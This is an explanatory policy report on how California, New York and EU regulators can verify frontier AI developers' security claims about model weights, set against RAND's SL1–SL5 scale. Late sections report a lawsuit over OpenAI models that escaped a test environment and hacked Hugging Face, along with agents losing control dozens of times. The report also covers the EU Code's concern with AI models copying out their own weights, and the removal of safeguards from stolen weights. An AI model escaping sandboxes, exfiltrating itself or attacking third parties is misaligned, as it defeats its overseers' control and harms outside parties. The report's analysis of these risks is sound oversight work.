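# How regulators check frontier AI developers' cybersecurity claims

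## What is a regulator being asked to verify?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies publish statements about how they protect their models from theft, and since 2025 California, New York and the European Union have attached legal duties to such statements. An official who receives one must decide how much of it to believe, usually without having seen the systems it describes.

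The problem became pressing in 2026, when California's duties took effect and the EU gained the power to fine developers under its own rules. That October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported that, according to people familiar with the company, staff had long warned that foreign governments could access its technology relatively easily.

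### Model weights and what a thief gains

A model's weights are the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that someone who has the weights can produce about 750 words for less than half a cent in computing costs. A thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and thought a thief might infer it from them.

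*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file is already a working product.

A stolen model can also be used without its developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. A thief would avoid that monitoring and could remove the trained refusals from the weights, then pass on an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that such a person would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push developers towards caution.

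How much protection a given model deserves is a separate question, and RAND called the debate over it lively. There is no point in guarding weights that a developer has already made public, which is why the California statute refers to "unreleased" weights, in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's paraphrase (*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

### Why nobody may notice

Most security promises that regulators have policed so far concern customer data, and a breach of customer data has victims outside the company. In October 2026, attackers used an employee's credentials to enter Fireworks AI, a firm that runs models for other businesses. According to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*, they reached Uber drivers' licence details and compromised model weights belonging to some customers. Public notices about the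 licence data listed 2,567 people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island. The businesses that had stored their weights with Fireworks suffered the direct loss from that part of the breach.

A frontier developer that keeps its own weights on its own systems has no such customer to inform if they are stolen. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place and the service running. Their size helps the defender a little, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot than a stolen password. But if the developer's own monitoring misses the transfer, probably nobody else will notice unless the thief publishes the file.

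Outsiders can test a promise about customer data by becoming customers. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million requests containing secret links and test logins, then watched for anyone trying to use them. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that links sent to the Chinese developer MiniMax were later opened, even where the customer had asked for no data to be kept. MiniMax answered that its own security system had opened some of them to check for threats, so the result is open to dispute. Outsiders have no obvious equivalent test for model weights, because a decoy file can reveal an intruder but only the developer can put one beside the real weights.

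The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Fireworks breach came later, and since that firm specialises in open models, the weights were probably customised versions of open models rather than a frontier developer's secret model. RAND had counted one earlier case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model leaked permanently, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Those cases became known because copies circulated online. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret, so the lack of documented thefts is weak evidence that none has taken place.

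### Four kinds of security claim

Developers' statements about security fall into at least four kinds, and each needs different evidence.

The simplest claim to verify is that a control exists. For example, a developer might state that two employees must approve any access to the model's weights. To check this, an inspector would want the written policy, the access system's settings and a sample of its logs, none of which takes rare expertise to review. Checking that the control covers every copy of the weights is harder. An attacker could steal an extra copy from a less secure server, however well the main store is guarded, so the inspector also needs a reliable inventory of every copy.

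A developer may go further and claim that a control works, for example that an engineer acting alone cannot get the weights out. Paperwork cannot establish this, so someone with an engineer's access has to try to get them out. RAND's recommended measures include such attempts, both automated and manual, as well as outside "red teams" (hired groups that imitate attackers). A failed attempt is good evidence that the system could withstand those testers on that day. That evidence becomes weaker as the software changes, and it doesn't show whether attackers with more time or better tools would also fail.

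Some claims name the attackers the defences should stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from the policy that Anthropic then had in force (the company rewrote it in 2026). Under its "ASL-3" standard, Anthropic undertook to check whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. State programmes counted only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. The paper's criticism that Anthropic had set no numerical threshold for containment is fair, since "highly" and "most" have no agreed measure. Even with a number, the claim would still be a prediction about an attack that may never happen. The evidence would have to include tests of the whole system, an account of what the named attackers can do, and a judgement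 of how closely the testers resembled them.

Finally, developers may claim that no breach has occurred. In November 2025 an intruder took data about OpenAI's business users from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. While still investigating, OpenAI reported "no evidence of any effect on systems or data outside Mixpanel's environment", according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. Such a statement is true whether investigators have searched thoroughly and found nothing or have barely begun. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know which logs existed for the period, whether an intruder could have altered them, and what the investigators looked for. Even then, it could conclude only that nobody detected a breach.

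Proving one security claim does little to prove another. A company can have every control it lists and still lose its model weights to a bribed employee, and a careless company can truthfully report that nothing has been stolen yet. Regulators need to be especially careful about inferring from a long list of controls that a company can stop a particular class of attacker, because a scale widely used by developers and policymakers appears to support that inference.

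### The RAND security levels

The scale comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 specialists from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. RAND first sorted attack operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. It then listed 38 ways of accessing model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed break-in, and had experts score how feasible each was for each class. RAND used those scores and further consultation to assemble five cumulative sets of protective measures, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same attacker definitions in 2026.

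| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
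| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

A developer that says it meets SL3 is therefore claiming both that certain measures are in place and that a certain kind of attacker would probably fail. Inferring the second claim from the first relies on expert opinion. RAND acknowledged this, and wrote that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

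At SL3, the link between the security measures and the protection they are meant to provide is reasonably firm. RAND's experts broadly agreed on what the level should involve, though they differed over whether to add or drop particular measures or make the standard slightly stricter or looser. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the level into 262 controls, adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue, and estimates that a developer could put them in place within six to twelve months. An auditor could work through that list, but someone would still have to judge whether the finished system would hold off a crime syndicate. Qualified people would probably reach similar judgements.

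However, RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5, the levels meant for state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on every fact about a data centre and still disagree about whether it meets either level.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates of the threat based on published cases will be too low. This is a problem for developers as well as regulators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. A developer could therefore be wrong even when it claims in good faith that it would withstand a foreign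 intelligence service.

Attack costs and past performance are also poor guides to whether a system can withstand a state. Security specialists often rate a system by what it would cost to break into, using figures such as the market price of an unknown flaw in a web browser. States keep stocks of such flaws and use them repeatedly, so another attack costs them far less than the price suggests. RAND also found eight attack methods that were feasible for states but probably out of reach for anyone else, so a defence can hold up against criminals for years without being tested against any of these methods.

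It is uncertain whether SL5, the highest level, can be achieved at all. It would put model weights behind eight independent layers of security (SL3 has two and SL4 has four), on a network with no connection to the outside world except where the model is serving customers. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop. It also defined SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by top-tier adversaries. *AI Security Priorities* still ranked defence against these adversaries among the hardest problems in the field in 2026. A developer that claimed SL5 this year for a model on public sale would need to explain in detail how it had met the level.

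Outsiders are mostly guessing which security levels developers have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate because no public source states the levels. The estimate placed most frontier laboratories somewhere between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### How evidence reaches an authority

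Regulators have several ways to get at a security claim, and the legal regimes differ in which they use.

Under disclosure, the developer publishes its claim, so anyone can compare it with later events or hold the company to it. But attackers can read it too, so a careful developer leaves out the details readers would need to check it. Confidential reporting eases that problem by sending the information only to an authority. California uses both methods. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) describes published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents to a state office. With either method, the authority still relies on the developer's own account.

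In executive certification, a company's leaders sign a statement to the regulator that the company complied with the rules. New York's financial regulator has used this method on banks and insurers for years. The signature adds no new technical evidence, but it may give a named person a reason to check that the statement is true before signing.

An auditor compares a company's practice with a written standard, using records, interviews and inspection. Audits suit claims that a control exists, and American electric utilities undergo them. Testing, which means attacking all or part of the system to see what happens, is the most direct way to learn whether a control works. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code through which developers can show compliance with the AI Act, expects independent testing and simulated attacks, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The usefulness of both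 audits and tests depends heavily on who carries them out and who sees the results. If an outside tester reports only to the developer, the regulator sees only the developer's summary.

Five authorities matter most for what follows. California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's disaster response, receives the incident reports, and the state's Attorney General can sue developers. New York divides the work similarly between its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and its own Attorney General. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models and can demand documents and answers from them.

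## What do California and New York make developers say about security?

California and New York both require the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under both laws, the framework must cover the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". California's requirement comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved an earlier version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments in March 2026.

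The duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

### A duty to describe, with no minimum standard

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also play one of a few roles in the incident, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers risks from how a developer stores a model, as well as from training and selling it. Storing a model's weights insecurely could therefore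 create a catastrophic risk if a thief could use the model to build a biological weapon.

A framework must cover ten topics, including security. The security practices it describes must address both theft and tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders. Neither law requires specific controls, sets a level on a scale such as RAND's, or specifies which attackers the defences must stop. A developer that guarded its weights only against amateurs, and honestly said so, would seem to satisfy the security clause.

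A framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and how it uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. But the legislators chose no particular standard and set no minimum amount of outside assessment. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summarized SB 53's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

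A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the two duties as identical, and for most topics they nearly are. But a company can describe its approach to access control by stating a principle, such as that only people who need the weights can reach them. To describe in detail how it handles access, it would have to explain who approves a request and how the system enforces the decision.

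A New York court might decide that the difference in wording was deliberate, since the rest of the list follows California's almost word for word. A developer would argue that the whole purpose of the amendments was to match California. The difference is probably real but modest, because California also expects a description of "practices". It could matter in a lawsuit over a framework that lacks detail. Both states penalise a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and such a framework would be easier to challenge under New York's text.

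### Which weights are "unreleased"?

Customers use many leading models over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Neither law makes clear whether the weights of such a model are "unreleased". If the word describes the weights, the security clause covers every model whose weights the developer has kept to itself. If it describes the model, the duty ends when the model launches, and a framework could leave out protections for every model on sale.

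Some evidence supports the narrower reading. Both laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and the report must give the model's "release date". The laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. So the legislators apparently considered a model released once customers could use it, even if nobody outside the company could copy the weights.

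The broader reading is better supported. Both laws define "model weight" separately, which suggests that "unreleased" describes the weights rather than the model. Their definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a frontier model's weights if someone dies or is injured, with no exception for models already on sale. The broader reading also makes more practical sense, because a thief gets a working model whether the theft happens before or after launch. The California Legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, but New York's law contains no such instruction. A developer that wanted to disclose as little as possible could still argue for the narrower reading.

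### How a description becomes enforceable

Both states require developers to keep the security promises they make, though neither dictates what those promises must be. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply is a violation in itself. For example, a company whose framework requires two employees to approve any access to the weights breaks the law if it regularly lets engineers in with one approval, even if nobody has stolen anything.

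Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so a misleading claim in a blog post or an interview could violate it. A claim about protecting customers' billing details would probably fall outside the ban, because the statement must relate to catastrophic risk or the framework.

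The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Sincere belief is not enough if a reasonable company would have checked. In the example above, executives might have had good reason to believe that staff were following the two-approval rule. That could excuse their public statement that the company complied, but the company would still be liable for breaking its own framework, because the exception applies only to false statements.

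The exception will matter most for claims about attackers. A developer that says it can stop criminal gangs, and then loses its weights to one, hasn't necessarily made an unlawful statement, because it may have had sound reasons for its confidence. A regulator would learn more from the evidence the company held when it made the claim, such as an internal test in which hired attackers got through, than from the theft. Neither law specifies whether the developer must prove its good faith or the state must disprove it.

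These rules give developers a reason to be vague, because a promise of "robust access controls" is much harder to break than a promise to require two approvals for access. New York also requires detail, but that will counter the incentive only if a court or regulator enforces it.

Developers must review their frameworks every year and may also revise them at any time. If a change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so for up to a month the public version could include commitments the developer has already dropped. Neither law requires anyone to approve the change or forbids a developer to weaken its security commitments.

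Transparency reports may be more useful to an investigator than the frameworks. For each new model, a large developer must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. Any statement about security in that summary is a dated claim about a particular model, so an investigator can compare it with records from the same period. However, neither law specifically requires the summary to cover security.

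### What a developer may redact

Both laws let developers redact parts of the documents they publish. The redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

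Allowing developers to redact what they publish is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the developer's judgement. Neither state has an official who reviews redactions before publication, and if a company says it has removed "details of network design", readers can't tell whether the missing paragraph describes a strong or weak defence.

The five-year rule does preserve evidence. If a regulator later suspects that a company misled the public, there should be a full version to compare with the company's practice at the time. But the rule covers only what a developer wrote and then redacted, so a developer that never put the detail in its framework has nothing to keep. New York's "in detail" wording could have its greatest effect here, because a developer that takes it seriously will write a full account and redact the sensitive parts, leaving a document that an investigator can demand.

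### Penalties and the lack of inspections

A violation in California can cost up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's law lets only the Attorney General sue for these penalties, and New York's expressly rules out private lawsuits. For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The total penalty would depend largely on how a court counted violations, because neither law specifies whether a promised control that was missing for a hundred days counts as one violation or a hundred.

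The bigger weakness is that neither law provides a routine way to discover a violation. Neither requires an audit, although Illinois has an audit law and California passed laws about AI auditors in 2026. Neither gives an authority express power to inspect a developer's systems. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and send it confidential summaries of certain risk assessments, but they don't have to send evidence that the security section of their framework is true.

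In California, employees may partly fill this gap. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act. This probably protects the engineers who guard the weights, since for this purpose the law counts a theft of weights that injures somebody or damages property as a critical safety incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. An engineer who knows that the two-approval rule isn't followed therefore has a protected way to report it. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent section, though other New York law may protect such an employee.

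### New York's registration and rulemaking powers

New York has created a dedicated regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

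Under the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. The Act sets no separate start date for registration. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three people who can answer official questions. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

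None of the listed items concerns security. But the Act also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", which might allow the office to ask how a developer protects its weights. If a developer then gave false information and failed to correct it, the office could, after a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day without waiting for the Attorney General to sue. That is trivial for such a company, though being caught lying to a regulator would presumably harm it more.

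The fee could be more useful than the form because it should allow the office to hire people who understand security without competing for money in the state budget. Developers pay all the direct and indirect costs of running the scheme. The Act divides these costs "pro rata" but doesn't specify whether by revenue, number of models or some other measure.

The office can also write rules, including rules that require additional reporting or publication. The Act specifically mentions requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office. Such a rule might let the office see the redacted material, because the Act gives developers the right to redact documents they publish but doesn't extend it to documents they send privately to the office. The office could then read the full security section and ask about anything that seemed implausible.

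Collecting those unredacted security plans from several developers would make the office an attractive target for the same intelligence services that might want the models' weights. The Act exempts incident reports and certain risk assessments from New York's public-records law but doesn't mention frameworks, so the office would have to rely on that law's general exemptions to keep the frameworks secret. A rule that went further and required audits or inspections would probably face a legal challenge, because the rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication.

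### The threat of federal pre-emption

Federal law could override both statutes. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

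An executive order doesn't normally displace a state statute by itself. That takes an Act of Congress or a federal regulation based on one. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He has also joined other attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI developers. A resulting federal law could add to the state duties or replace them.

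### Enforcement so far

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. As Nolan reported, the Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before release.

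OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only where high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had concluded from indirect tests and internal expert judgement that the model lacked this ability, though it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this and should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

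The dispute shows how much a developer can gain from unclear drafting. If the framework supported OpenAI's reading, the company complied. If not, OpenAI could still argue that its statements about compliance were honest and reasonable, although that would not excuse a failure to follow the framework. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published the framework and a safety report on the model. An outsider would find it much harder to bring a similar complaint about the security of model weights, because evidence that a company ignored its access rules would be in its private logs.

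California filed its first major lawsuit over a frontier developer's security practices on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The case is about containing models rather than protecting their weights from theft, but it tests whether a state can hold a developer to its public assurances about security. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure test environments and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes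 After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts the penalties sought at $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million maximum. But SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, while here Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and test environments and to give up profits from the practices he is challenging. For a regulator worried about badly guarded weights, an order to fix the defences could be more useful than a fine.

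The investigation also suggests what an Attorney General can obtain without inspection powers. In late September Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But if the complaint is accurate, a developer under formal investigation can still withhold the details for weeks.

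Bonta also had an advantage he might not have in a case about stolen weights, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI had publicly connected it to its own tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state.

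## What do signatories of the EU Code promise about security?

The European Union sets a minimum standard for security, which California and New York do not. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that hold its weights. The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means models that match the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. It has applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce it only from August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

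The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes the vague term "adequate" more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues and published in July 2025, contains ten commitments, the sixth of which covers security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use the Code to show compliance with the Act.

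Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a signatory complies with the AI Act. If a signatory broke a security commitment, the AI Office could use that as evidence, but it would presumably still have to show that the signatory's protection was inadequate, because breaking the Code isn't automatically illegal. In California, by contrast, a developer that ignores its own framework is breaking the law.

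### The Security Goal

Under Commitment 6, signatories must keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release of their models "acceptable", by criteria that each developer sets and justifies in its own framework. They must protect a model until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted, so the duty continues after the model goes on sale, a point the American laws leave open.

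The developer must first write a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

The Code's glossary defines the outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the target. This almost exactly matches the outside attacker in RAND's SL3, although the definition doesn't mention RAND.

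The definition of insiders is broader and less exact. It covers senior managers, disgruntled researchers, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy themselves out, as well as accidental leaks. But it sets no budget or skill level, so a developer has more freedom to decide how determined an insider it must be able to stop.

The Code doesn't name state attackers. A developer has to include them in its security goal only if they count as "expected", and the Code has no test for that. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service was interested in it. But it has a strong reason to leave states out, because its defences must meet the goal it sets. A developer that listed the most capable states would in effect be promising SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024.

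The Code also does not rule out counting only states' broad, untargeted attacks, as Anthropic's earlier ASL-3 standard did. If a developer's goal omits states or includes only some of their methods, an official should therefore ask what the developer expects and why.

### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, but it covers more models as downloadable ones improve.

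The Code doesn't specify which capabilities count when comparing a model with a downloadable rival, or how to measure them. A model might be worse than the rival at most tasks but better at biology, and that ability could be the reason to guard it. The safest reading is that the model must be inferior in every respect that matters for systemic risk, but a developer could argue for comparing overall scores instead.

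The AI Office may also find it hard to check whether developers are using the exemption properly. A developer that does less testing because its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one must justify that claim in its report to the AI Office, but the list of required contents doesn't include a justification for using the security exemption. An exempt developer must still comply with Article 55, though it would presumably argue that light protection is adequate for such a model.

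### The measures in Appendix 4

A signatory's defences must meet its Security Goal and include the measures in Appendix 4, which lists 25 objectives and at least one way to achieve each. These measures are a minimum, so a developer that implemented all of them would still fall short of its goal if ten professionals could steal the model weights.

Some measures are ordinary office security, such as multi-factor login, email filtering and prompt software updates. The more specific ones concern the weights:

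- The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location where it stores weights, and an alert goes off if anyone copies them to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, with the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypts them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
- Only people and software that need access to the weights get it, and the developer reviews the permissions at least every six months.
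- Staff and contractors who could obtain the weights, or control the systems that manage access to them, undergo background checks.
- Models run inside sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights.

An inspector could compare the register with storage records to look for copies the developer missed. Background checks and access reviews also leave records that an auditor can sample.

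Encrypting the weights in storage and transit doesn't protect them while the model is running, because a computer normally has to decrypt them to run it. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping the weights in a protected area that the machine's other software, and even its operator, should not be able to read. The hardware can also produce a signed report of which software is running there, a process called remote attestation. The Code calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a developer may decide that it isn't yet practical for a large model. The developer would still have to meet the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights while they are in use.

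A developer can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, it might keep its encryption keys in a separate, heavily guarded key-management system instead of on the type of chip that the appendix names. It would then have to explain to the AI Office how that system meets the objective of preventing unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit, perhaps by showing who can request a key and what happens when someone tries to copy one.

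This flexibility is reasonable, since companies run very different data centres and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But it makes the official's job harder, because judging an alternative takes an engineer who understands both designs, whereas anyone can check whether a key is on a particular chip. Developers may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, so one that lacks a control early in training isn't necessarily breaking the Code.

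### When outsiders check the defences

The appendix lists measures for checking whether the defences work, including frequent red-teaming, rewards for people who report security flaws, tests of staff integrity, and a team that responds to alerts. The red team does not have to come from outside the company.

The developer needs independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The developer makes both judgements, at least at first. The largest AI companies employ many security specialists and are unlikely to call their own expertise inadequate. This provision is probably the weakest part of Commitment 6, because skilled staff can still overlook flaws in a system they built, or hesitate to tell their managers that it fails.

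The Code is stricter about testing what models can do than about reviewing security. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators for these tests unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain why in its report, but it doesn't have to explain the lack of an outside security review.

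### What the AI Office and the public receive

A signatory describes its security to the AI Office in a Model Report, which it must provide by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, it must state the Security Goal, describe every security measure in place, and explain how those measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's 2024 study as an example of such guidance. If the signatory has replaced any listed measures with its own, it must also justify the replacements in the report.

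The explanation is the most valuable part. Developers that sign the Code must explain in writing why their controls should stop a given attacker, which neither California nor New York requires. An official can then check the argument for weak steps. For example, a report might claim that the company can stop a malicious insider but describe no way to stop an administrator who controls both the weights and the alerts. The official could spot that gap without visiting a data centre.

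The Code requires a "detailed justification" of why a model's overall risks are acceptable but only "a description" of its security. Some security sections may therefore lack useful detail, at least until the AI Office clarifies what it expects. The office can request more information, but it has to know what to ask for.

The developer must also attach any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. This gives companies an incentive not to commission reviews, since they may have to hand over any that turn out to be critical.

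Signatories promise to send the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, unless national security laws that bind them require redactions. This exception could matter most for claims about state attackers. If a developer used classified intelligence from its own government to plan its defences, the law might forbid it from showing that evidence to European officials.

The AI Office may also learn about a developer's security measures late. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late and send an interim version first. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable but doesn't have to describe the security measures. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns how its developer protects it. Commitment 6 applies throughout development, but the Model Report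 isn't due until the model reaches the market, so a thief might steal an unreleased model's weights before any official has read how they are protected.

For its most capable models, a developer must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also do so if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security measures, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to include the Security Goal. Outsiders might therefore learn that a company encrypts its weights without learning whether it is trying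 to stop criminals or foreign intelligence services. Developers have no strong security reason to withhold the goal, because knowing which attackers a company aims to stop, without knowing its defences, would give attackers little help.

### How the security floor changed

The Code's security commitment originally used RAND's scale. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories committed to security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters explained that comments on the first draft had asked for more concrete measures, and said they expected further comments on the level they had chosen.

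| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Well-resourced non-state groups, with SL3 as the benchmark | Ten professionals, several months, €1 million, with no RAND level |
| States | Developers that expect state attacks "encouraged" to aim for SL4 or above | Goal must include "other expected threat actors" |
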